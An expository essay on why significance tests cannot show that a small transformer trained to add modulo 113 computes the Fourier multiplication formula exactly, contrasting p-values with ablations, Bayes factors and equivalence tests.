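# Why a significant result cannot show that a neural network computes an exact mathematical identity

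## The claim to be shown: a network that adds modulo 113

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets them by trial on examples. Nobody writes down the procedure the trained network follows. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to recover this procedure from the weights and from the numbers that pass between the network's layers. So far, researchers have recovered only fragments of the procedures in large networks. For a few small networks trained on arithmetic, they have proposed complete descriptions, stated as equations.

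Read literally, each of these answers is an exact claim, meaning that an equation holds without error for every input in a stated set. Researchers mostly offer statistical evidence that the weights follow a pattern so strong that chance would hardly ever produce it. Such evidence can establish that some structure is present, but not that the equation holds. Judging how far it falls short requires knowing the equation, the inputs it covers and the arithmetic it assumes.

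The usual example is a network that adds two numbers modulo 113. It comes from *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained such networks and analyzed the internal workings of one. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) still treat the task as a standard testbed in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*.

### The task and the network

Addition modulo 113 is ordinary addition followed by taking the remainder on division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Both inputs and the answer are whole numbers from 0 to 112. The whole task therefore fits in a table of 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries, one for each pair of inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) contrasts two ways of fitting such a table: storing each entry separately, or computing them all with one rule. The two methods can agree on every entry already seen.

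Each input number reaches the network as a one-hot vector, a list of 113 entries with a 1 in that number's place and 0 everywhere else. This encoding contains nothing about size or order. The vector for 5 is as far from the vector for 6 as from the vector for 90, so any arithmetic in the network has to come from training. The network outputs 113 logits, one score for each possible answer, and its answer is the one with the highest logit. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan add a fixed rule for breaking ties. The margin is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit of any wrong answer, so the network's answer is right when the margin is positive.

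Nanda and colleagues used a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the type of network behind today's language models. It reads three symbols: a, b and an equals sign. An embedding matrix turns each one-hot vector into a list of 128 numbers. Because a one-hot vector picks out one column of the matrix, this step is a look-up table with one column for each input number. Four attention heads then combine the lists for a and b into weighted averages, with weights that depend on a and b. Next, each of 512 hidden units computes a weighted sum and replaces it with zero if it is negative (an operation called ReLU). Two further matrices turn the hidden units' values into the 113 logits.

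They trained the networks on 30 per cent of the pairs, about 3,830, for 40,000 passes, using weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero. They tested the networks on the remaining pairs, nearly 9,000. The networks soon got every training pair right but failed on the others. Accuracy on the test pairs climbed to nearly 100 per cent only after around 10,000 passes. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. It was the reason for examining the inside of the network, because something other than a memorised list had to be producing the answers on the test pairs.

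### The Fourier algorithm

The numbers 0 to 112 are evenly spaced around a circle when each number a is at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k, called the frequency, is the number of times the sequence goes around the circle before returning to its start. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. Full turns don't change the final position, so a sum and its remainder after division by 113 land on the same point.

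A network of this kind represents each angle by its coordinates, the cosine and sine. It has to turn the separate cosines and sines for a and b into a score for each candidate answer c. Nanda and colleagues propose a four-step procedure for doing this, which they call Fourier multiplication.

1. Look up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), for a handful of frequencies.
2. Combine them by the angle-addition identities: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
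3. For each candidate c, compute cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
4. Add up the results over the frequencies, each with its own positive coefficient α.

The embedding matrix is supposed to carry out step 1, and the attention heads and hidden units step 2. Steps 3 and 4 need no further multiplication of one varying quantity by another. For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so a fixed matrix can do the rest. Written as one formula, the claimed logit for the answer c is

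L(a, b, c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), with wₖ = 2πk/113.

The values of this formula are the ideal logits, which the network would produce if it followed the formula exactly. The few values of k in the sum are the key frequencies. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely, they are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Four other training runs, from different random starting weights, each ended with a different set of three or four key frequencies.

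The formula scores the right answer highest because a cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns, which here requires k(a + b − c) to be a multiple of 113. Since 113 is prime and k is not a multiple of it, a + b − c must itself be a multiple of 113, and only one c in the range satisfies that. When the modulus is not prime, a wrong answer can tie with the right one. With modulus 6 and frequency 2, for example, an answer that is off by 3 gets the same score. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extend the argument from addition modulo 113 to composition in any finite group. They give an algorithm that includes the Fourier algorithm as a special case, and prove that its score is always highest at the right answer. The maximum is unique when the matrices that represent the group's elements are all different.

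In exact arithmetic, one frequency would be enough, but the margin would be tiny. With frequency 14 alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. Frequency 35 gives that same wrong answer −0.990, so adding the two waves removes the near-tie. But frequency 35 still gives an answer wrong by 16 about 0.96, and a further frequency, such as 52, is needed to lower that answer's score. If all five key frequencies have coefficient 1, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.59.

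### One case by hand

With modulus 7 the whole calculation fits on a page. Take a = 3 and b = 6, so that the right answer is 9 − 7 = 2, and begin with frequency 1, which makes w = 2π/7. To three decimals, cos(3w) = −0.901, sin(3w) = 0.434, cos(6w) = 0.623 and sin(6w) = −0.782. The identities give

cos(9w) = (−0.901)(0.623) − (0.434)(−0.782) = −0.222,

sin(9w) = (0.434)(0.623) + (−0.901)(−0.782) = 0.975.

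These are the coordinates of the number 2 on the circle, except that the cosine is off in the last digit: cos(2w) is −0.223 to three decimals. The identity is exact, and the error comes from rounding the four inputs. Step 3 scores each candidate, and step 4 adds the waves for frequencies 2 and 3, here with all coefficients equal to 1.

| Frequencies | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 | c = 5 | c = 6 |
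|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.223 | 0.623 | 1 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.901 |
| 1 and 2 | −1.123 | 0.401 | 2 | 0.401 | −1.123 | −0.277 | −0.277 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The answer is 2 in every row, and the margin grows from 0.377 to 1.599 to 3.5. Modulus 7 has only three distinct frequencies, and when all three are present, the wrong answers all get exactly the same score. Zhao gives the general version, in which an average over all frequencies equals exactly 1 at the right answer and 0 at every other, so the whole addition table can be written exactly in terms of waves. He adds that a network does not have to implement this expression literally. The network for modulus 113 has 56 distinct frequencies available and relies almost entirely on five of them.

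### Four claims that sound like one

"The network adds modulo 113 by the Fourier algorithm" can mean any of the following.

1. The answer is right on every input: for each of the 12,769 pairs, the highest logit is the one for (a + b) mod 113.
2. The logits equal the formula: for each pair and each of the 113 candidates, 1,442,897 values in all, the network's logit is the ideal logit.
3. The internal steps satisfy the identities: the embedding holds the cosines and sines of step 1 for all 113 numbers, the hidden layer holds cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) for all 12,769 pairs, and the output matrices read the logits off from these as in steps 3 and 4.
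4. The network would do the same on inputs outside the set of 12,769.

Claim 1 is about the answers a program prints when it computes with machine numbers. The program typically keeps about seven significant decimal digits and rounds after every operation, so even the order in which it adds a long sum can change the last digit. One can also state claim 1 for real numbers, by treating the stored weights as exact fractions and imagining the network evaluated without rounding. The two versions agree on every pair whose margin is too large for the accumulated rounding error to reverse, but can disagree on a pair where the top two logits nearly tie.

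Claim 2 is worth discussing only in its real-number version. The logits a computer prints are fractions, while the cosines in the formula are irrational apart from the value 1. No choice of coefficients gets around this, because if every ideal logit were a fraction, the algebraic symmetry between the cosines would force all 56 frequencies to appear in the sum, and the claimed formula has five. So the printed logits of a working network cannot equal the formula, whatever its weights. Claim 2 therefore has to mean that the network with these weights, evaluated in real arithmetic, has a residual of zero on every input, where the residual is the difference between the network's output and the formula's prediction. That is a far stronger statement than a good fit like that of Nanda and colleagues, whose fitted formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the logits.

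A network can satisfy claim 1 and fail claim 2, and one such case has been proved. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse an idealised two-layer network in which every hidden unit carries a single frequency, all frequencies appear equally often, and squaring replaces ReLU. They prove that its logits have a peak at a + b and two spurious peaks, half as high, at 2a and 2b. For 3 and 6 modulo 7, the spurious peaks fall on 6 and 5. Up to a common factor, the logits are 2.5 for the right answer 2, 0.75 for each of 5 and 6, and −1 for the rest. For 1 and 1, which also sum to 2, all the peaks coincide and the top logit is 6. The network answers both pairs correctly, but its logits differ between them. The formula depends on a and b only through their sum, so no choice of coefficients can make it equal the logits.

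The trigonometric identities in claim 3 are theorems that hold for all real angles, so they need no evidence. It is uncertain whether certain quantities inside the network are the cosines and sines that the identities relate. This is also a statement about real numbers, with the stored weights taken as exact. The argument uses a slightly simplified outline of the network, which omits a direct connection that carries numbers past the hidden layer to the output. Nanda and colleagues leave this connection out because removing it did not change the accuracy. Removing it did raise the loss, the penalty that training reduces, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.12 × 10⁻⁷. That increase is negligible for a description of how the network mostly works, but an exact version of claim 3 would have to include the connection.

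In real arithmetic, claim 3 implies claim 2, and claim 2 implies claim 1 if the coefficients are positive. Neither converse holds. A large enough look-up table could store the ideal logits for every pair without adding any angles, and some trained networks get the right answers by a different procedure, nicknamed the "pizza" algorithm.

Claim 4 is independent of the other three, and it has no definite meaning until the inputs are specified. They cannot be the 70 per cent of pairs held back from training, because those are among the 12,769 pairs that claims 1 to 3 already cover. Nor can the number 113 be an input, since the encoding has no position for it. One can, however, feed in a vector that is not one-hot, such as one with ½ in the position for 3 and ½ in the position for 4. If the embedding holds exact cosines and sines, the network receives the midpoint of two points on the circle.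 That midpoint lies in the direction of 3.5 but inside the circle, at a distance of cos(w/2) from the centre, which is about 0.925 for frequency 14. An algorithm stated for points on the circle does not specify what the output should be in this case. One would again have to choose between real numbers, which allow infinitely many such mixtures, and machine numbers, which allow a very large but finite number.

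### What a significance test tests

Someone who wants to show that there are waves in the weights could test one row of the embedding matrix, which is a list of 113 numbers, one for each input from 0 to 112. A significance test begins with a null hypothesis, the statement that the test tries to reject. Here the null hypothesis could be that the 113 numbers are independent random noise. *Robust detection of periodic time series measured from biological systems* (Ahdesmäki, Lähdesmäki and colleagues, 2005) describes a suitable test, which was developed by the statistician Ronald Fisher. The test splits the list into its 56 frequencies, measures the power at each, and divides the largest power by the total to give a number g. A large g is evidence of a wave. The p-value is the probability, calculated as if the null hypothesis were true, of a g at least as large as the one observed. If the p-value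 falls below a threshold chosen in advance, often 0.05, the tester rejects the null hypothesis and calls the result significant. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and it is even further from being the probability that a particular formula is false.

The 0.05 threshold is also meant for a single test. The embedding has 128 rows, and if all of them were noise, about six would still pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) deliberately demonstrates this problem in a language model with entirely random weights. A search over many internal directions, with no correction for their number, found correlations with the sentiment of film reviews at p below 0.05.

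If the noise is normally distributed, Fisher's formula gives the exact p-value. A row in which one wave carries half the power and noise the other half has g = 0.5 and a p-value of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵. A row of six equally strong waves with no noise has g = 1/6 and a p-value of about 0.0025. The half-noise row is therefore more significant than the noise-free row, with a p-value about twelve orders of magnitude smaller.

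## What a significant result says about the claim

The half-noise row gets the smaller p-value because g depends only on the share of power in the strongest wave, not on whether the row fits a formula. With 56 frequencies, one wave needs only about 12 per cent of a row's power for p to fall below 0.05, whatever the other 88 per cent contains. A row can also get a small p-value without being a cosine. A step that is +1 on one half of the circle and −1 on the other has about 81 per cent of its power at a single frequency, which gives a p-value of roughly 10⁻³⁸.

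The percentage of a row's variation that the claimed formula leaves unexplained is near 100 for pure noise and 0 for the exact identity. Rejecting "no periodic structure" rules out values near 100 but leaves every lower value possible, and the exact identity is only one of those values.

The same gap appears in work on larger networks. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines features found by sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's internal activity into candidate concepts. The screening test rejected every null feature, but ablation experiments, which remove part of a network and measure the effect, supported only some of the features that passed.

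### Making the exact claim the null hypothesis

A tester can also turn the question round and try to reject the exact claim. One of the quantities that Nanda and colleagues read off the hidden layer should be a multiple of cos(w(a + b)) at frequency 14. The angle-addition identity then requires equal coefficients on cos(wa)cos(wb) and sin(wa)sin(wb). They found 44.6 and 43.6, which amounts to

44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb) = 44.1 cos(w(a + b)) + 0.5 cos(w(a − b)).

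The last term depends on the difference between the inputs, which does not appear in the formula. If the exact claim were true, the term's coefficient would be 0 instead of 0.5.

Suppose a tester who does not know these numbers estimates both coefficients from pairs drawn at random, with repeats allowed. Other terms make up about 7 per cent of the variation in this quantity and act as noise here. The table shows roughly what to expect. The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error, and an estimate more than about two standard errors from zero is significant at the 0.05 level.

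| Pairs drawn | Standard error | Distance from "no wave", in standard errors | Distance from "exact", in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.19 | 37 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.38 | 117 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 370 | 4.2 |

With 100 pairs, the tester has about a 7 per cent chance of rejecting the exact claim, barely more than the 5 per cent chance if the claim were true, so failing to reject it is very weak evidence for it. With 10,000 pairs, the tester rejects both "no structure" and "exact structure" from the same data. A deviation one tenth the size would also be detectable, but it would take a hundred times as many draws.

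A general theorem behind this is proved in *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026). It applies to rules for asserting a claim about a network's internal mechanism that assert a false claim with probability at most α, whatever the mechanism is. Such a rule can succeed only if the network is some positive distance from every mechanism that would make the claim false, where distance is the average information that one trial gives for telling the two apart. At distance zero, the rule asserts the claim with probability at most α, however many trials there are. At a positive distance, a rule that is sure to assert the claim needs on average at least log(1/α)/distance trials.

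The theorem deals with one-sided claims, for example that a success rate exceeds 90 per cent. The number of runs needed to establish such a claim grows as the inverse square of the gap between the true rate and the threshold. He, Wu and colleagues certified 220 of 223 such claims about language models. They had chosen claims for which a pilot study put the rate at least 0.2 percentage points clear of the threshold. The reasoning extends to equations. Any network that satisfies an equation is close to others that miss it by less than the rounding error and output the same logits. The gap is then zero, so no number of runs can certify the equation.

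### The published fit

Researchers can test the network that adds modulo 113 on every input, so they don't need to sample. Nanda and colleagues read ten quantities off the hidden layer, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, and compared each with a multiple of cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)). Each pair of coefficients multiplies the two products in the angle-addition identity.

| Frequency | Cosine pair | Variance explained | Sine pair | Variance explained |
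|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 44.6 and 43.6 | 93.2% | 44.1 and 44.1 | 93.5% |
| 35 | 40.7 and 43.6 | 96.8% | 41.8 and 41.8 | 96.5% |
| 41 | 44.8 and 44.8 | 97.0% | 44.5 and 44.5 | 97.0% |
| 42 | 64.6 and 68.5 | 96.4% | 67.8 and 67.8 | 96.4% |
| 52 | 60.5 and 65.5 | 97.4% | 64.5 and 64.5 | 98.2% |

These fits are very good, but they show, without any p-value, that the exact claim is false for this network. When the best multiple of a wave explains less than 100 per cent of the variance, at least one input has a nonzero residual, and a shortfall of several per cent is far too large to be rounding error. The same is true of the logits, where the five-term formula explains 95 per cent of the variance.

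The sine pairs all match to the printed precision, but any network that treats its two inputs alike would produce this match, because swapping a and b exchanges the two products in the sine identity. The swap leaves both products in the cosine identity unchanged, so the cosine pairs are a better test, and four of the five are unequal. This inequality accounts for little of the misfit, however. At frequency 14 it contributes less than 1 per cent of the unexplained variance, and the rest comes from smaller terms of other kinds.

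The output matrices fit much better. Nanda and colleagues multiplied them together and approximated the product with cosines and sines of the five key frequencies. The residual was under 0.55 per cent of the size of the whole. Because variance scales with the square of size, the residual accounts for less than about 0.003 per cent of the variance. Nearly all the misfit in the logits must therefore arise earlier, where the network combines a and b.

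The four other training runs give similar results, with 92.7 to 99.3 per cent of variance explained. One of them also deviates from the formula at frequency 40, where the cosine and sine parts have strengths of 98.2 and 81.3. The formula requires equal strengths, because only then do the two parts combine into cos(w(a + b − c)). The mismatch adds a small wave in a + b + c, which peaks at an answer that is usually wrong.

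High accuracy does not guarantee a close fit to the formula. Nanda and colleagues also trained a network on 80 per cent of the pairs. It got more than 99.95 per cent of its test pairs right, but its two key frequencies explain only 63.9 per cent of the variance in its logits. Even in the better-fitted networks, the percentage of variance explained is an average, so it does not limit how badly the formula can fail on a single pair.

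### What the ablations add

A wave can be present in the hidden layer without affecting the answers, so a good fit does not show that the network relies on it. Nanda and colleagues tested this by ablation, deleting frequencies from the logits one at a time. Deleting any of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably, while deleting any of the other 51 did not raise it. They also removed from the hidden layer the ten directions that carry the key frequencies to the logits. The loss rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Keeping only those ten directions halved the original loss.

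They also replaced parts of the network with the formulas that were supposed to describe them. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains more than 85 per cent of the variance. Replacing these units with their formulas raised the loss by 3 per cent and left the accuracy unchanged. Keeping only the parts of the formulas that depend on a + b lowered the loss by 77 per cent. Replacing the logits themselves with the five-term formula lowered the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

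This is strong evidence that the five waves produce the answers, much stronger than a significance test on the embedding. It is also evidence against the claim that the network computes the formula exactly. If the logits equalled the formula, replacing them with it would not change the loss. The loss fell to about a fifth of its original value, so the real logits must also contain something else, which makes the network slightly worse.

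One likely source is the attention heads. The network multiplies a wave in a by a wave in b using attention weights that should rise and fall in proportion to a wave, but the weights pass through a sigmoid, which is an S-shaped curve. A straight line explains 97.5 per cent of the variance in the sigmoid's output, and replacing the sigmoid with that line lowered the loss from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.12 × 10⁻⁷.

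### Where the randomness comes from

Nanda and colleagues describe the periodic structure as "unlikely to occur by chance", but a trained network is a fixed function that gives the same logits for the same pair every time. Calculating a p-value therefore requires specifying what could have turned out differently, such as the choice of inputs, the random seed that set the starting weights, or the weights themselves.

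If the inputs are a random sample, the p-value concerns the inputs that the tester did not draw. Sampling is often the only option for a language model, since nobody can list every prompt. He, Wu and colleagues examined the common practice of estimating a success rate on a batch of prompts and declaring that the true rate exceeds a threshold whenever the estimate does. When the true rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, this practice still declared that it exceeded the threshold 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 per cent of the time with 2,000. For addition modulo 113, a tester can avoid this problem by testing every pair of inputs.

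Results from several random seeds support conclusions about the training procedure, with each network counting as one observation. All five of Nanda and colleagues' main runs ended with a handful of key frequencies. Five successes out of five are compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 55 per cent. Even a rate of 100 per cent would not show that any one of the networks follows the formula exactly. Networks trained by the same procedure can also differ internally. He, Wu and colleagues trained 30 small networks to track whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. All 30 were always right, but ten needed two hidden units to carry the answer, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

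A test with random weights compares the trained network with untrained ones of the same design. If the untrained embedding consists of independent normal draws, the null hypothesis is the same as in Fisher's test. In the general recipe from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the tester applies the same analysis to B randomised networks, counts how many score at least as well as the trained one, adds 1, and divides by B + 1 to get the p-value. With 100 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. A trained network that beats all 100 gets this value whether the formula explains 60 per cent of its variance or all of it.

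Such a comparison can still be informative. The same paper reports a test of whether a simple classifier could identify the sentiment of film reviews from the layers of BERT, a language model. The classifier did far better than random guessing on every layer, but on no layer did it do significantly better than on the same layer of networks with random weights. The paper nevertheless calls ruling out such false findings "a low bar".

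There are also different ways to randomise. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses two null directions to test whether pushing a network's internal state in a particular direction has a special effect on its output. The first is a random direction that matches the usual spread of the internal states, which shows whether any typical direction would have done as well. The second comes from running the fitting procedure on shuffled labels, which shows whether the procedure alone can produce the effect. A claim could pass one comparison and fail the other, so a p-value is hard to interpret without knowing its null hypothesis.

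### Exact wording for approximate fits

Two recent papers use the word "exact" for results of this kind. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, trained a recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time, to add modulo 113. Under the heading "Exact Implementation of Fourier Multiplication", he fits waves in a + b to the network's final internal state. The relative errors for the six key frequencies range from 0.0033 to 0.0169, a closer fit than in the transformer. Removing any one frequency left the accuracy at 99.4 per cent or higher, and removing all six brought it down to chance. The measurements support the description of the algorithm well, with errors that are small but not zero.

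In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) studied an image generator that receives pictures of two letters standing for numbers from 0 to 22 and produces a picture of the letter for their sum modulo 23. They set out to prove that certain internal terms "genuinely compute the exact modular addition". For the four main frequencies, the expected waves explain 87 to 96 per cent of the variance. One cosine pair has coefficients of 171,404 and 181,490, which differ by about 6 per cent.

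In both papers, "exact" may be meant to identify the network's algorithm. Kim and colleagues say they want to distinguish a wave in the sum from an arbitrary periodic pattern, and their fits serve that purpose. But a reader who takes "exact" to mean that an equation holds without error would be misled.

### Bayes factors for an exact claim

A significance test can only reject its null hypothesis or fail to reject it, but Bayesian statistics also allows evidence in favour of a null hypothesis. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. Multiplying the prior odds of the two hypotheses by the Bayes factor gives their updated odds. An exact claim can gain support this way because it makes a more precise prediction than the alternatives.

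Berger and Delampady (1987), in *Testing Precise Hypotheses*, found that Bayes factors and p-values conflict dramatically for hypotheses of this type. An estimate 1.96 standard errors from zero gives p = 0.05 if the errors are normal. The best-supported alternative to "exactly zero" is that the true value equals the estimate, and even that makes the data only 6.8 times more probable than "exactly zero" does. Someone who began with even odds should therefore still give the exact hypothesis a probability of at least about 13 per cent.

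How much support the exact claim gets depends on the alternative hypothesis it is compared with. For example, the estimated coefficient of the unwanted term at frequency 14 might be 0.5. The alternative must specify which values other than zero are plausible, and a common choice is a normal distribution centred on zero, whose width is the typical deviation expected. The table gives the Bayes factor in favour of "exactly zero", and values below 1 favour the alternative.

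| Typical deviation under the alternative | 1,000 pairs drawn | 10,000 pairs drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 0.006 |
| 50 | 55 | 0.06 |

With 1,000 pairs, the same data are either neutral or favour the exact claim by 55 to 1, depending on the alternative. The 55 to 1 result comes from a poor alternative that predicts deviations as large as the main wave. With 10,000 pairs, all three comparisons correctly favour the alternative over the exact claim, because the true coefficient is not zero. But an alternative that predicts deviations too small to measure predicts the same data as the exact claim, so its Bayes factor stays at about 1 and the data cannot distinguish the two.

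The prior odds matter too. If someone spreads their prior belief smoothly over all possible deviations, any single value, including zero, has probability zero, and no data can change that. The exact claim therefore needs its own nonzero prior probability. In a comment on the paper, Casella and Berger (1987) suggested that precise hypotheses of the type Berger and Delampady consider are not common. An exact claim about a network is such a hypothesis, but it seems to deserve a low prior probability. Training adjusts thousands of weights and stops after a set number of passes, which gives little reason to expect two coefficients to agree to the last digit.

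The claim that the network answers every pair correctly is a more promising candidate, because each answer is either right or wrong. Suppose a tester checks 500 different pairs at random and finds no mistakes. This result favours a perfect network over one that gets 1 per cent of the table wrong by about 170 to 1, but over one that gets a single unknown pair wrong by only 1.04 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 against a single mistake takes 12,131 checks, or 95 per cent of the table. Even after 12,768 checks the ratio is finite, though large, and the one remaining pair could still be wrong. Unless some argument connects the pairs to one another, certainty requires checking all of them.

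### When an approximation is enough

Many scientific purposes do not require certainty. Nanda and colleagues wanted to explain grokking, the delayed success on the test pairs. They tracked how well the network would do with only the key frequencies and how well it would do without them. In their main run, the key frequencies began to matter after about 1,400 passes through the training data, but the loss on the test pairs did not drop sharply until after about 9,400. They concluded that the network builds the new procedure gradually and later removes what it had memorised. A formula that misses 5 per cent of the variance in the logits is accurate enough for explaining grokking in this way.

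Their wording mostly reflects how well the formulas fit. In the abstract, they write that they "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm, but in the body they write that the hidden units "approximately compute" their formulas and that the logits are "well approximated". Taken together, they claim to have listed every step of the algorithm and that each step holds approximately.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly treats explanations in general as simpler stand-ins for the network, to be judged by how well they predict its behaviour, including under interventions. On this view, an explanation can be useful without being exact, provided researchers report how much error remains. They still have to decide how much error is acceptable, and an equivalence test requires them to set that limit before they see the data.

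## Testing for closeness instead of difference

Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test starts from the assumption that the deviation is too large to tolerate, so the tester has to provide evidence of closeness. Pharmaceutical researchers developed such tests to show that a new, cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommended the simplest version to psychologists, who often wrote "no effect" when they had only failed to find one. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “non-significant” results*, still list that mistake among the most common in the scientific literature.

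### Two one-sided tests

Let μ be the true mean residual over some set of inputs, and let δ be the equivalence bound, the largest deviation the tester has decided to tolerate. The null hypothesis is that μ is at most −δ or at least δ. The tester takes a random sample of n residuals, with mean M and standard deviation SD, and tests each half of the null hypothesis separately:

t_L = (M + δ) / (SD/√n) and t_U = (M − δ) / (SD/√n).

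The quantity SD/√n is the standard error. A large positive t_L is evidence that μ is above −δ, and a large negative t_U is evidence that it is below δ. With several hundred observations and a threshold of 0.05, the tester rejects the null hypothesis if t_L is at least 1.65 and t_U is at most −1.65. The two tests need no correction for multiple comparisons, because μ cannot lie beyond both bounds at once and a pass requires both tests. If μ lies beyond one bound, the test on that side gives a false pass at most 5 per cent of the time.

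Using a confidence interval leads to the same result. The tester computes the 90 per cent interval, M ± 1.65 standard errors, and rejects the null hypothesis when the whole interval lies between −δ and δ. The level is 90 per cent because each of the two tests leaves out 5 per cent at one end.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A tester samples 400 inputs and finds a mean residual of 0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the standard error is 0.1/20 = 0.005. With a bound of 0.02, the two statistics are

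t_L = (0.004 + 0.02)/0.005 = 4.8 and t_U = (0.004 − 0.02)/0.005 = −3.2.

With a bound of 0.02, both one-sided tests pass, and the larger of the two p-values is about 0.0007. With a bound of 0.005, the statistics are 1.8 and −0.2. The second would have to be below −1.65 to pass, so the test fails. The 90 per cent interval runs from about −0.004 to 0.012, which fits inside ±0.02 but not inside ±0.005.

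An ordinary significance test on these numbers gives a statistic of 0.8 and p = 0.42, so the mean residual is not significantly different from zero. With only 25 inputs, p would be 0.84, which is also not significant, but the 90 per cent interval would run from −0.030 to 0.038, too wide to establish closeness even at the more generous bound. A small sample therefore makes an equivalence test harder to pass, even though it makes a nonsignificant difference easier to obtain.

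With a large sample, a deviation can be significantly different from zero and still pass as small. The unwanted term at frequency 14 in the network of Nanda and colleagues, with its coefficient of 0.5, is a case in point. Take a bound of 1, chosen here only for illustration, which is about 2 per cent of the main wave's 44.1. These are the results to expect if the estimate comes out at 0.5:

| Pairs drawn | 90 per cent interval | Significantly different from 0? | Significantly within ±1? |
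|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.5 to 2.5 | No | No |
| 1,000 | −0.1 to 1.1 | No | No |
| 10,000 | 0.3 to 0.7 | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows are inconclusive. In the third, the tester can conclude that the exact claim is false and that this particular error is small.

### Why the bound cannot be zero

To establish an exact claim in this way, the tester would have to set the bound at zero. The null hypothesis would then be that μ is at most 0 or at least 0, which covers every possible value, including the one the tester hopes to establish. Both statistics would equal M divided by the standard error, and no data can make that number both at least 1.65 and at most −1.65. Lakens therefore calls it "statistically impossible" to support the hypothesis that an effect is exactly zero.

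Any bound above zero is within reach, but the cost rises steeply as the bound shrinks. If the true mean is exactly zero, a sample of about

n = (1.645 + 1.645)² × (SD/δ)²

gives a 90 per cent chance of passing. With the standard deviation of 0.1 from the example, that is about 271 inputs for a bound of 0.02, about 4,330 for 0.005 and about 2.7 million for 0.0002.

### What a small mean leaves open

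The worked example tested the mean residual, where positive and negative residuals cancel. The invented figures could have come from 208 residuals of +0.1 and 192 of −0.1. Every residual would then be five times the bound of 0.02 in size, and the test would still pass with a p-value of 0.0007.

The mean residual cannot test the claimed logit formula. For any pair of inputs, the formula's values add up to zero over the 113 candidate answers, because each cosine runs through complete cycles. The mean residual over all candidates therefore equals the network's mean logit, whatever frequencies and coefficients the formula contains. A formula with five wrong frequencies would get the same mean residual as the right one. Adding the same amount to all 113 logits would also change the mean residual without changing the network's answer.

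The remedy is to test a quantity in which positive and negative residuals cannot cancel, such as the mean absolute residual or the fraction of variance the formula fails to explain. These quantities are never negative, so a single one-sided test against an upper bound is enough. In the example of the 208 and 192 residuals, the mean absolute residual is 0.1, so the claim of closeness within 0.02 fails. But the mean absolute residual is still an average, so bounding the error on every input requires a different kind of argument.

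### Choosing the bound

The best bounds come from the intended use of the result. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter, gives an example from evolutionary psychology, the hypothesis that women's faces redden during the fertile phase of the cycle as a signal to men. Measurements of 22 women showed an increase in redness, but it was too small for the naked eye to detect. A change that people cannot see cannot work as a visual signal, so the limit of human vision set a bound that did not depend on the data.

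For a network that adds modulo 113, the margin can likewise set the bound. When all five coefficients equal 1, the ideal logits have a margin of at least 2.4. If every residual, and not just their mean, is smaller than half of that, 1.2, the network's answer must agree with the formula's. This bound is enough for someone who cares only about the answers, but predicting the loss requires a much tighter one, because the loss depends on the size of the margin.

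When no such reason is available, Lakens suggests setting the bound at the smallest effect that the planned sample could reliably rule out. For a comparison of two groups of 100 people, this is about 0.41 standard deviations. This is a practical starting point, but it makes the tolerance depend on the budget. A bound derived from measurement noise has a similar weakness. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compares two kinds of probe, small models that read information from a network's internal state, across ten language models. The null hypothesis is that their scores differ by at least 0.03 on average. This bound is twice a tolerance of 0.015, which is based on how little the scores vary across the top three layers. Such a bound identifies differences that are small relative to ordinary variation, but those differences may still matter.

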